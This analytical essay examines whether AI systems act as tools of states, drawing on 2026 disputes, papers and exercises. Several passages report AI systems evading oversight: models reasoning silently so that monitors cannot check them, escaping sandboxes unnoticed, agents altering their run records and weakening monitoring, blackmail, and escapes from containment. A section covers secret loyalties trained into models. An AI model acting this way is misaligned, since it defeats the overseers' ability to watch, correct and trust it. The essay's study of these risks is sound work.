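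One reason is that models need to write less down. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. A summary of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't check a plan that the model didn't need to write down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

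In another experiment, researchers told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). Because the researchers told the model to escape, the experiment measured its ability to do so rather than its inclination. The monitor caught nearly all of the cases that required the most complex actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

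Some agents have interfered with oversight without being asked to. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. This is close to what critics predict, because an agent with its own aim would have a reason to avoid being watched. It is also consistent with an agent that treats monitoring as an obstacle to its task. OpenAI could tell what the agents were doing because they described it openly in their written reasoning, which an agent committed to scheming would be unlikely to do.

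The finding that no agent in ordinary use has pursued an independent goal is therefore only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. A year without a case would be strong evidence that such agents are rare if monitors would catch nine out of ten of them, but weak evidence if they would catch only one in ten. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and the true rate may be falling.

### What would settle the question

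On the evidence so far, AI systems mostly pursue the tasks people give them, but they sometimes choose methods their users would have forbidden. Many more incidents of that kind would do little to show whether these systems behave as instruments. A single well-documented case in ordinary use would be stronger evidence that they do not, if an agent had already finished its task and still acted to keep itself running, gain access or avoid correction.

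Experimenters can test how far misbehavior depends on instructions by changing the instructions and keeping everything else the same. If a model stops working around restrictions once it can complete the task without doing so, the task was driving the behavior, as defenders of the tool framing would expect. If agents doing accounting, translation and programming all began collecting passwords they didn't need, their tasks would not explain it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this kind of work as much harder than testing capabilities, because researchers have to find out what a model will do when it gets an opportunity, not just what it can do.

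Another useful measure is whether unwanted behavior persists after developers try to fix it. The unreleased Claude model that stopped its attack on its own behaved as a designer would want, and so far retraining seems to have ended the blackmail. If such repairs keep working, including in situations unlike those used in training, the behavior will look more like an ordinary defect. The comparison with a defective tool will become hard to defend if the behavior returns in new forms, or returns only when there are no signs of a test.

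Companies could supply much of this evidence by publishing how many runs they examined along with the incidents they found. They could also treat unwanted behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. In July, Mythos 5 described its situation as a simulation when it was pressuring a real person.

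## Do states control the AI built under their jurisdiction?

Even if an AI system always obeyed orders, the question of who gives them would remain. State-centric theories usually answer that the state does, but what that means depends on whether the government can make AI companies do what it wants, and whether a few officials can command the government's own AI without the consent of the rest. It also depends on how much control the public has over the government, which can be very little even when the government has great power over companies.

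### Stopping companies and compelling them

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access to an AI model within days. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) reports that by June 13 the company had suspended Fable 5 while disputing the security concerns behind the order. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

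The order worked because users never had a copy of either model. They sent requests to computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and Anthropic could cut off access. If the company had published the models for anyone to download, the order would have come too late for copies already abroad. The episode is therefore strong evidence of a government's power over a company, but weaker evidence of its power over AI.

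Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether the government could also make a company do something it had refused to do. According to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic was the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and on February 26 Anthropic refused.

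The next day President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and allowed six months to switch to another supplier (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). On March 3 he formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Former officials, including a former CIA director, objected in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that the power to do this was meant for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. A March 6 memo obtained by CBS News gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

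Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. By then the Pentagon had also narrowed the ban on contractors to their defense work. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, but about a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, notes that this guidance could change again depending on the litigation.

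The courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, and on November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably rehear the case.

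Either the lawsuits or the military's dependence on Claude could explain the August reversal, but there is better evidence of dependence. In March, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition away from Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. The National Security Agency also kept testing Mythos, because its officials thought that finding and fixing weaknesses in military systems would be much harder without it.

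The Pentagon did not depend on one company for long, however. Live in the Future, a website, reports that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, soon had agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's most secure networks. A government with eight suppliers can do without one, unless that one is far ahead of the others or all eight insist on the same limits.

In all these cases the government was better at stopping a company than at compelling it. It could block a model's users or exclude a supplier, just as it can refuse a license to export advanced chips. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it did not accept the clause. In its ultimatum, the Pentagon had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private production for national defense (Grantham-Philips (2026), *What to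 know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Using it would have been a harder test of the government's power to compel a company. In a loss of control, the power to stop a company matters more than the power to compel it, provided that the company can still stop its AI.

### Competence and control

Governments had trouble directing AI contractors long before this dispute. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) explain that governments hire companies for expertise that officials lack, and that the more expert a company is, the harder it is for officials to judge its work or replace it. Governments can regain control by imposing strict rules or doing the work themselves, but they then lose some of the speed and expertise they were paying for. No arrangement gives them the most control and the most expertise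 at once, so they are never satisfied with one for long.

Through its Future Combat Systems program, the US Army tried to build networked teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army treated Boeing, the main contractor, more like a partner than a supplier, and the Pentagon struggled to oversee a company whose workforce and skills exceeded its own. The Army eventually canceled the program.

Johansen and Kruck argue that when a government has to trade companies' competence against its control over them, fast technological change pushes it towards competence and strong competition with rival states pushes it towards control. They apply this argument to American policy on autonomous weapons since the 1990s.

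| | Moderate rivalry between states | Strong rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | 1990s: government and companies pool their research | Mid-to-late 2010s: government builds its own capacity |
| **Strong technological change** | 2000s to mid-2010s: voluntary guidelines, little oversight | Early 2020s: heavy use of companies under binding rules |

In the 1990s the United States outspent China on defense by about thirteen to one. By 2015 the ratio had fallen to 3.7 to one, and the Pentagon was trying to build its own AI expertise. It set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 but could not compete with private employers for talent. In the early 2020s it turned back to private companies for that expertise, while the government imposed more rules on them. American producers opposed one of these rules, a ban on exporting AI chips to China.

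These shifts do not follow party lines. The effort to build up government capacity began under Obama and peaked in Trump's first term, although Republicans might have been expected to favor private business. But four periods in one country are a small sample, and the dates depend on judgment. Johansen and Kruck call technological change moderate in the later 2010s partly because the number of AI patents leveled off. Yet in those years AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. If change was in fact strong, the theory wrongly predicts binding rules for that period.

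The theory fits the events of 2026. Both pressures were strong, and in that case it predicts strict contract terms, penalties for refusing them and dissatisfaction with the result, all of which occurred in the Anthropic dispute. The American government also tried to build what it needed for itself and mostly gave up, which counts against the realist expectation that governments will do so.

### Sovereignty over AI and through AI

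Some commentators claim that technology companies are becoming sovereign powers. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, instead expect companies and states to become entangled, cooperating on some matters and fighting over others. They distinguish two meanings of sovereignty. The first is a status that states reserve for themselves, which a government asserts *over* AI when it regulates or punishes a company. The second is the work a government does, such as defending its territory or collecting taxes, often with private help. A government that relies on companies' AI for this work exercises sovereignty *through* AI.

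A state's authority over AI companies can conflict with its access to their systems. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he asserted the Pentagon's authority over the company but gave up a system his forces were using in a war. India's government has said it must have its own "sovereign AI", while the American company Nvidia presents its chips as essential to any country with that aim.

Most countries use advanced AI built under another country's jurisdiction. In *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report that the main reaction abroad to the Fable order was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch" over other countries' access. According to the memo, most governments are trying to manage their dependence rather than end it. They look for leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap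 energy or a large market. A country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then find other suppliers.

A government with complete authority over a company would still have only as much control over AI as the company has. Johansen and Kruck define a state as in control when its contractors neither underperform nor develop or use technology in ways it does not want. Their definition does not cover a contractor that is surprised by its own technology. An order to OpenAI not to attack anyone would not have prevented its agents' break-in in July. The government could have required a more secure test environment, but only if its officials had known enough to ask for one, which is again a problem of competence.

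### Who commands the state's own AI

Talk of "the state" can also hide disagreements within a government. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite contrary comments from the Commerce Secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, ruled Anthropic out as a vendor but called Mythos a "national security moment" (MeriTalk). Waltz could reasonably treat such disagreements as unimportant, but they matter more if AI lets one faction act without the others' support.

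*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that possibility. So far, anyone trying to seize power illegally has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet president, but their coup failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow.

Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 will cooperate is about 1 percent (0.8 to the power of 20). If AI systems run most of the forces and the plotters need only three people, the chance rises to about 51 percent. Real officers watch one another and tend to join the side that seems to be winning, so the 1 percent figure is too low for many countries, but needing fewer people would still help the plotters.

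Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways people could use AI to take over a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would then behave normally in every agency that bought it until whoever it was loyal to gave an order. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the takeover, hack opponents or design weapons.

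In all of these cases the AI is an obedient instrument, so the tool framing handles them well, but state-centrism handles them badly because it treats the state as a single actor. A foreign government might see the same flag, army and even president the morning after, and on that view nothing would have changed.

No one has yet carried out such a coup, and people still make up nearly all of any country's armed forces. The argument is about what would become possible as their share fell. The proposed remedies include AI that refuses to help with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and purchases from several suppliers so that no single developer can corrupt every system.

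Some of these remedies conflict with what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. A clause allowing all lawful uses does not permit a coup, but someone has to decide what is lawful while events are unfolding. If the supplier may not set limits and the model does not refuse orders, the official giving the order decides. Trump's June memorandum removes another possible check by banning vendors from disabling a system. The public needs military AI to refuse the right orders, but the Pentagon's worry is also reasonable, because an army needs AI that refuses very few orders. In the appeals court's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

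### The public's hold over the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how ordinary people could slowly lose influence over their government and its companies, even if the government controlled those companies and its officials obeyed the law. This would not require a coup, an escaped AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, though nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems cannot run without people. For more than a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers, who spend much of it on what they want.

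States also depend on workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up and follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed governments to become more responsive. States had to build schools to get skilled workers, and they had to offer soldiers something in return for fighting willingly.

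If AI can do this work, a government depends less on its people. Suppose its revenue is 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on what people earn and spend. A strike by half the population would cost it at least 40. If AI does most of the work and only 10 comes from those taxes, the same strike would cost it about 5. AI could also do the work of police and surveillance agencies, so the government would have less to fear from protests and less need for officers who might refuse to break them up.

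Governments would have good reasons to make each of these changes. AI officials would be cheaper and faster and would not take bribes, and a country that kept people in every job might fall behind its rivals. AI would also be better at pursuing whatever goals existing incentives reward, including harmful ones such as making products addictive.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one part of the problem will make another worse. For example, if AI takes most jobs, a government can tax the profits and give everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their work. In a mild outcome, people would live comfortably and still vote, but their votes would decide little. In the worst outcome, they could no longer secure food or basic freedoms. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly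 what its operator asked.

Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar revenue rather than taxes. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway has been rich in oil for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its citizens kept their political rights. Retired people do little paid work in any democracy, and politicians still seek their votes. These cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. None of them removed the need for human labor altogether, though. Norway still needs engineers, teachers and police officers, and retired people live among relatives who work.

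State-centric theory fits this scenario oddly well. The competition that makes states alike in Waltz's theory would also push them to replace people with AI. A state run mostly by machines would still be one of his "like units". His theory could keep predicting alliances and wars correctly without revealing that the people the state was supposed to protect had lost their say in how it was run.

### The realist reply

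Realists can answer that states have dealt with powerful companies and disruptive technologies before. The British East India Company ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000 soldiers, until Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of America's railroads for the war effort, and the government ran them until 1920. AI companies have no armies, and the police can reach their offices, staff and data centers. Anthropic switched off its best models within days of being told to restrict them.

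This is a strong reply to the claim that companies will replace states, but it is less reassuring about the AI itself. After 1858, thousands of the East India Company's European soldiers protested that no one had asked them about the transfer, and many left rather than serve the Crown. A government that nationalized an AI company would likewise need the engineers to stay, and it would acquire any flaws in the company's models along with its computers and contracts. The reply also doesn't show that the public would keep control of the enlarged state.

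Some future events would help settle these disagreements. If governments meet their own deadlines for replacing leading suppliers without losing capability, and if government staff can test, run and shut down a model without the company's engineers, realists will be right about companies. If officials repeatedly back down without a court order, companies have more power than realists think. It would also be informative if one official could redirect a large force of AI systems without a second person's approval, or if inspectors could not find out whose orders the systems would follow.

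Evidence about the public will take longer to gather. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labor's and capital's, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A fall in labor's share would not prove their case, because voters might still get what they wanted. They would be right if governments that drew more of their revenue from AI became less responsive to strikes, protests and elections than similar governments that still depended on their citizens' work for revenue. If no such difference appeared after labor's share had fallen a long way, the institutions would have proved more robust than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

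## Does the framing change what analysts and officials see?

Critics argue that the tool framing keeps analysts and officials from looking for evidence about how AI systems behave and who controls them. If the critics are right, we would expect security scholars to write little about AI that no one controls, and officials facing an attack by such an AI to be slow to suspect it. But either pattern could also occur because scholars and officials know about the danger and think it improbable.

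### What scholars write about

In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Ingvild Bode reviewed what scholars of world politics had written about AI. She found four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. She also found three newer lines of work: rethinking what technology is, criticizing the idea of an AI arms race, and studying actors other than the great powers.

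AI outside anyone's control is not one of the seven, though parts of the subject appear under other headings. Scholars of ethics, for instance, ask which tasks people should hand to machines and how to keep the machines in check. The new actors in Bode's review are technology companies and the countries of the Global South, not AI systems. She cites the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023 as an example of companies' increased influence, although the governments there also signed a declaration that listed unintended problems of control among the risks. Her definition allows for loss of control, since she borrows a computer scientist's description of AI as an attempt to make machines that can do more than people programmed them to do.

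Bode's account of strategic studies, the part of the field most concerned with military power, is close to the critics' complaint. She finds that its scholars mostly add AI to their existing concepts and see no pressing need for new ones. They treat technology either as neutral tools that states use for their own ends, or as a force with its own logic that states can only adapt to. Neither view fits an individual AI system that pursues an outcome nobody wanted but that people might still be able to correct.

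Bode's nine-page review has to leave a good deal out, however, and it appeared before RAND's list of five problems and the incidents of 2026. A count of articles would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one for uncontrolled AI. Researchers at the College of William & Mary have shown how to do it by collecting data on 8,710 articles that twelve leading journals published between 1980 and 2017. *Public Health Research in Mainstream International Relations Outlets*, posted on Duck of Minerva in March 2020 as Covid-19 was spreading around the world, uses the data to show that relatively few of the articles dealt with public health.

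Xiao (2021), in *International cooperation against existential risks*, argued that the field neglects pandemics and climate change as well as the risks of AI because of its state-centrism and its narrow, short-term idea of the national interest. If she is right, the tool framing can't fully explain the neglect of AI risks, since pandemics and climate change are not usually seen as tools of governments. A count of articles on uncontrolled AI would therefore need to compare it with pandemics and climate change. The count would be evidence of the tool framing's effect only if uncontrolled AI got less attention than other dangers that scholars consider about as serious and likely.

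### A danger set aside openly

The 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how specialists treat a danger they already know about. Two of its editors, Mitre and Predd, had drawn up RAND's list earlier that year. In a footnote, the editors explain that "stability" and "instability" generally refer to conflict between states, and add that AGI might also have profound effects on economies and institutions without leading to such conflict. Most of the introduction's section on "The Problem of Control" is about how governments could prevent attacks on one another's AI projects.

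Fearon's chapter gives a view on four of RAND's five numbered problems. On the other, artificial entities with their own agency, he writes, "I do not have considered views on (4)." He limits his subject without denying the problem, and readers can see exactly what he left out and look for it elsewhere.

An unstated omission is harder to spot and can affect the advice. Sarah Kreps defines AGI as "not an artificial person" but a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning. She thinks the most dangerous time is before it arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so faster and more open development could make the world safer. In her view, once AGI exists, rival governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade. If their forecasts roughly agreed, they would be less likely to end up in a war neither wanted.

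Kreps thinks AGI might still sometimes make things up, and she wants armed forces to test for such errors and prepare for them, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. But a system that skewed its forecasts toward an outcome it favored would be a different problem. If two governments had trained their systems in similar ways, both sets of forecasts might be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement would not be good evidence that they were accurate.

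Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, comes to the opposite conclusion about speed in the same volume and thinks competition is already making companies cut corners. By 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks with a model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The three leading companies' own safety policies also allow them to relax their safeguards if others do.

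Brundage expects these accidents to become more serious as governments adopt AI for national security. He describes four kinds of crisis: a war that automated forces escalate before people can intervene, a preemptive attack on a rival, a biological or cyber attack that AI makes possible, and a loss of human control. The editors' four-page introduction covers his argument about cutting corners, cyberwarfare and biological weapons but omits the loss of control, so an official who read only the introduction would not learn that a contributor had warned of it.

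### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Exercises come closer than articles to showing what officials would do in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser.

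In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The government did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

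In every run, players debated who was most likely behind the first attack. Whether China was involved was a central question, but they also considered terrorists and an uncontrolled AI. Their preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. RAND published no tally of whom they suspected first.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
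| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

Players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help secure the world's networks. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because players who feared another attack leaned toward more aggressive action.

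An example with invented numbers shows how the framing could do damage at this point. One group of officials puts the chance that China is responsible at 70 percent and the chance that terrorists are at 30 percent. A second group gives uncontrolled AI a 5 percent chance and divides the other 95 percent between China and terrorists. Both groups then receive evidence that is ten times as likely if an uncontrolled AI is responsible as if anyone else is. The second group should raise its estimate for AI to about 34 percent (0.5 divided by 1.45), which is high enough to justify calling Beijing before moving any ships. A group that had started at 1 percent would reach about 9 percent. The first group would stay at zero, because ten times zero is zero, so leaving a danger out can do much more harm than thinking it unlikely.

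The players also lacked many capabilities they wanted. They had no quick way to study an AI model, find out who had made it or tell whether it had attacked by accident, and many noted that the people with the right skills mostly worked for private companies. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they did not know which were most vulnerable. Foreign companies might have made many of these machines, and the players would need those companies to cooperate.

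In the second turn, players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also wanted to strike back at the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that any response would depend on. Players still worried about states, and asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting the chaos.

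They identified some steps that would protect a government even if it had guessed wrong about who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution would be a serious practical problem, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the framing. The groups were small, the designers had scripted the ending, and RAND made minor changes to the scenario between runs. The first turn already involved both suspicion of foreign governments and proposals to contain AI agents, so players did not have to come up with the idea of an uncontrolled AI themselves. RAND also had no comparison group, such as players who received the same facts without any mention of AI agents.

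Officials have had an easier time with real incidents because the companies involved have identified their own agents. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in that July, a congressional subcommittee asked the company for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. American officials can evidently respond to an AI acting on its own once someone has told them about it.

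Next time there may be nobody to tell them. The same report cites an August *WIRED* article about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had also escaped containment. If such a model attacked an American hospital, investigators might find Chinese software running on Chinese servers and reasonably conclude that China had ordered the attack.

### Do analysts simply think the danger unlikely?

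Some of the best evidence on this question comes from a survey in the same report, which the Institute for Security and Technology conducted with support from the Future of Life Institute. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, 111 American national security specialists responded, most of whom had worked in government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

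Yet when they chose the three greatest threats that AI posed to American security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries. Only 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI, which was the closest of the four leading answers to a loss of control. These specialists ranked misuse first even though they did not consider a loss of control improbable. They may have expected most such cases to be minor, since an agent that escapes human control for only an afternoon would also count. Only one in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more.

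The sample may be unrepresentative. The institute sent 350 invitations, mostly through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already considered AI important may have been more likely to answer. At most 97 respondents gave an estimate of 10 percent or higher. If everyone who did not respond would have given a lower estimate, the median for all 350 would have been below 10 percent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result could depend on who replied.

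Asking about a danger can also make people take it more seriously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes an earlier survey in which half the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea. By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their worries and found that existential threats were not a leading concern.

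The two results are compatible, because someone might give a disaster a 5 percent chance when asked but seldom think about it otherwise. The results also weaken the case against the framing. AI researchers have no professional reason to center their thinking on states, so if they also rank the danger low, security scholars may do so for the same ordinary reasons.

A third possibility is that analysts see the danger but consider it somebody else's subject. Fearon's chapter fits this explanation best, since he named the problem without judging how likely it was. Hegseth's strategy is closer to the view that the danger is small, because he ranked imperfect alignment below the risk of moving too slowly.

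### A study that could tell the explanations apart

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied omissions of this kind by asking people to estimate how often various faults would prevent a car from starting. When the researchers left several major faults off the list, people, including experienced mechanics, raised their estimates for "all other problems" far too little to make up for the missing faults.

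In a similar experiment, researchers could give about 600 working analysts and officials the same file about an unexplained cyberattack and divide them at random into three equal groups. The first group would write down every cause that investigators should rule out, however improbable. The second would get a ready-made list of causes that included uncontrolled AI. The third would get the same list, but with uncontrolled AI replaced by another cause that is easy to overlook, such as a faulty software update. This would test whether people give more weight to any cause they see on a list. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each cause, recommend a response, and revise both after receiving evidence that pointed to an uncontrolled AI.

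If analysts omit the danger because they judge it unlikely, many in the first group should still write it down, since the instructions ask for improbable causes. The second group should give it a low probability, and both groups should raise their estimates when the new evidence arrives. If the framing keeps analysts from seeing the danger, few in the first group should mention it, and they should attribute the new evidence to a government or a criminal gang. The second group should give the danger a much higher probability than the first, and seeing it on a list should affect estimates more than the faulty update does.

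Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the framing from ignorance of AI safety. Before the exercise, they could ask participants how far they agree that a technology's effects depend on its users, and how much they know about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety concepts. If the framing causes the omissions, then among participants who know equally much about AI safety, those who hold it most firmly should omit uncontrolled AI most often.

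Groups of 200 would usually be large enough to detect a difference if 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other mentioned uncontrolled AI. A cheaper study could examine published articles and record how often authors who leave out uncontrolled AI give a reason. Reasons like Hegseth's would support the view that they consider the risk small, and statements like Fearon's would suggest that they leave it to others.

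Even if the researchers found that the framing hides the danger, officials might not do better without it, because they might start to see uncontrolled AI where there was none. The researchers would therefore also need files about attacks that a government had ordered. Suppose that adding uncontrolled AI to the list raised the share of real cases that analysts recognized from 20 to 60 percent, but also raised false alarms from 2 to 10 percent. If 20 of every 1,000 attacks came from uncontrolled AI, analysts would recognize 8 more of them and wrongly blame AI for about 78 more of the other 980. A false alarm would do little harm if officials only made a precautionary call to a rival government, but a great deal if they shared details of their defenses with the government that had attacked them.
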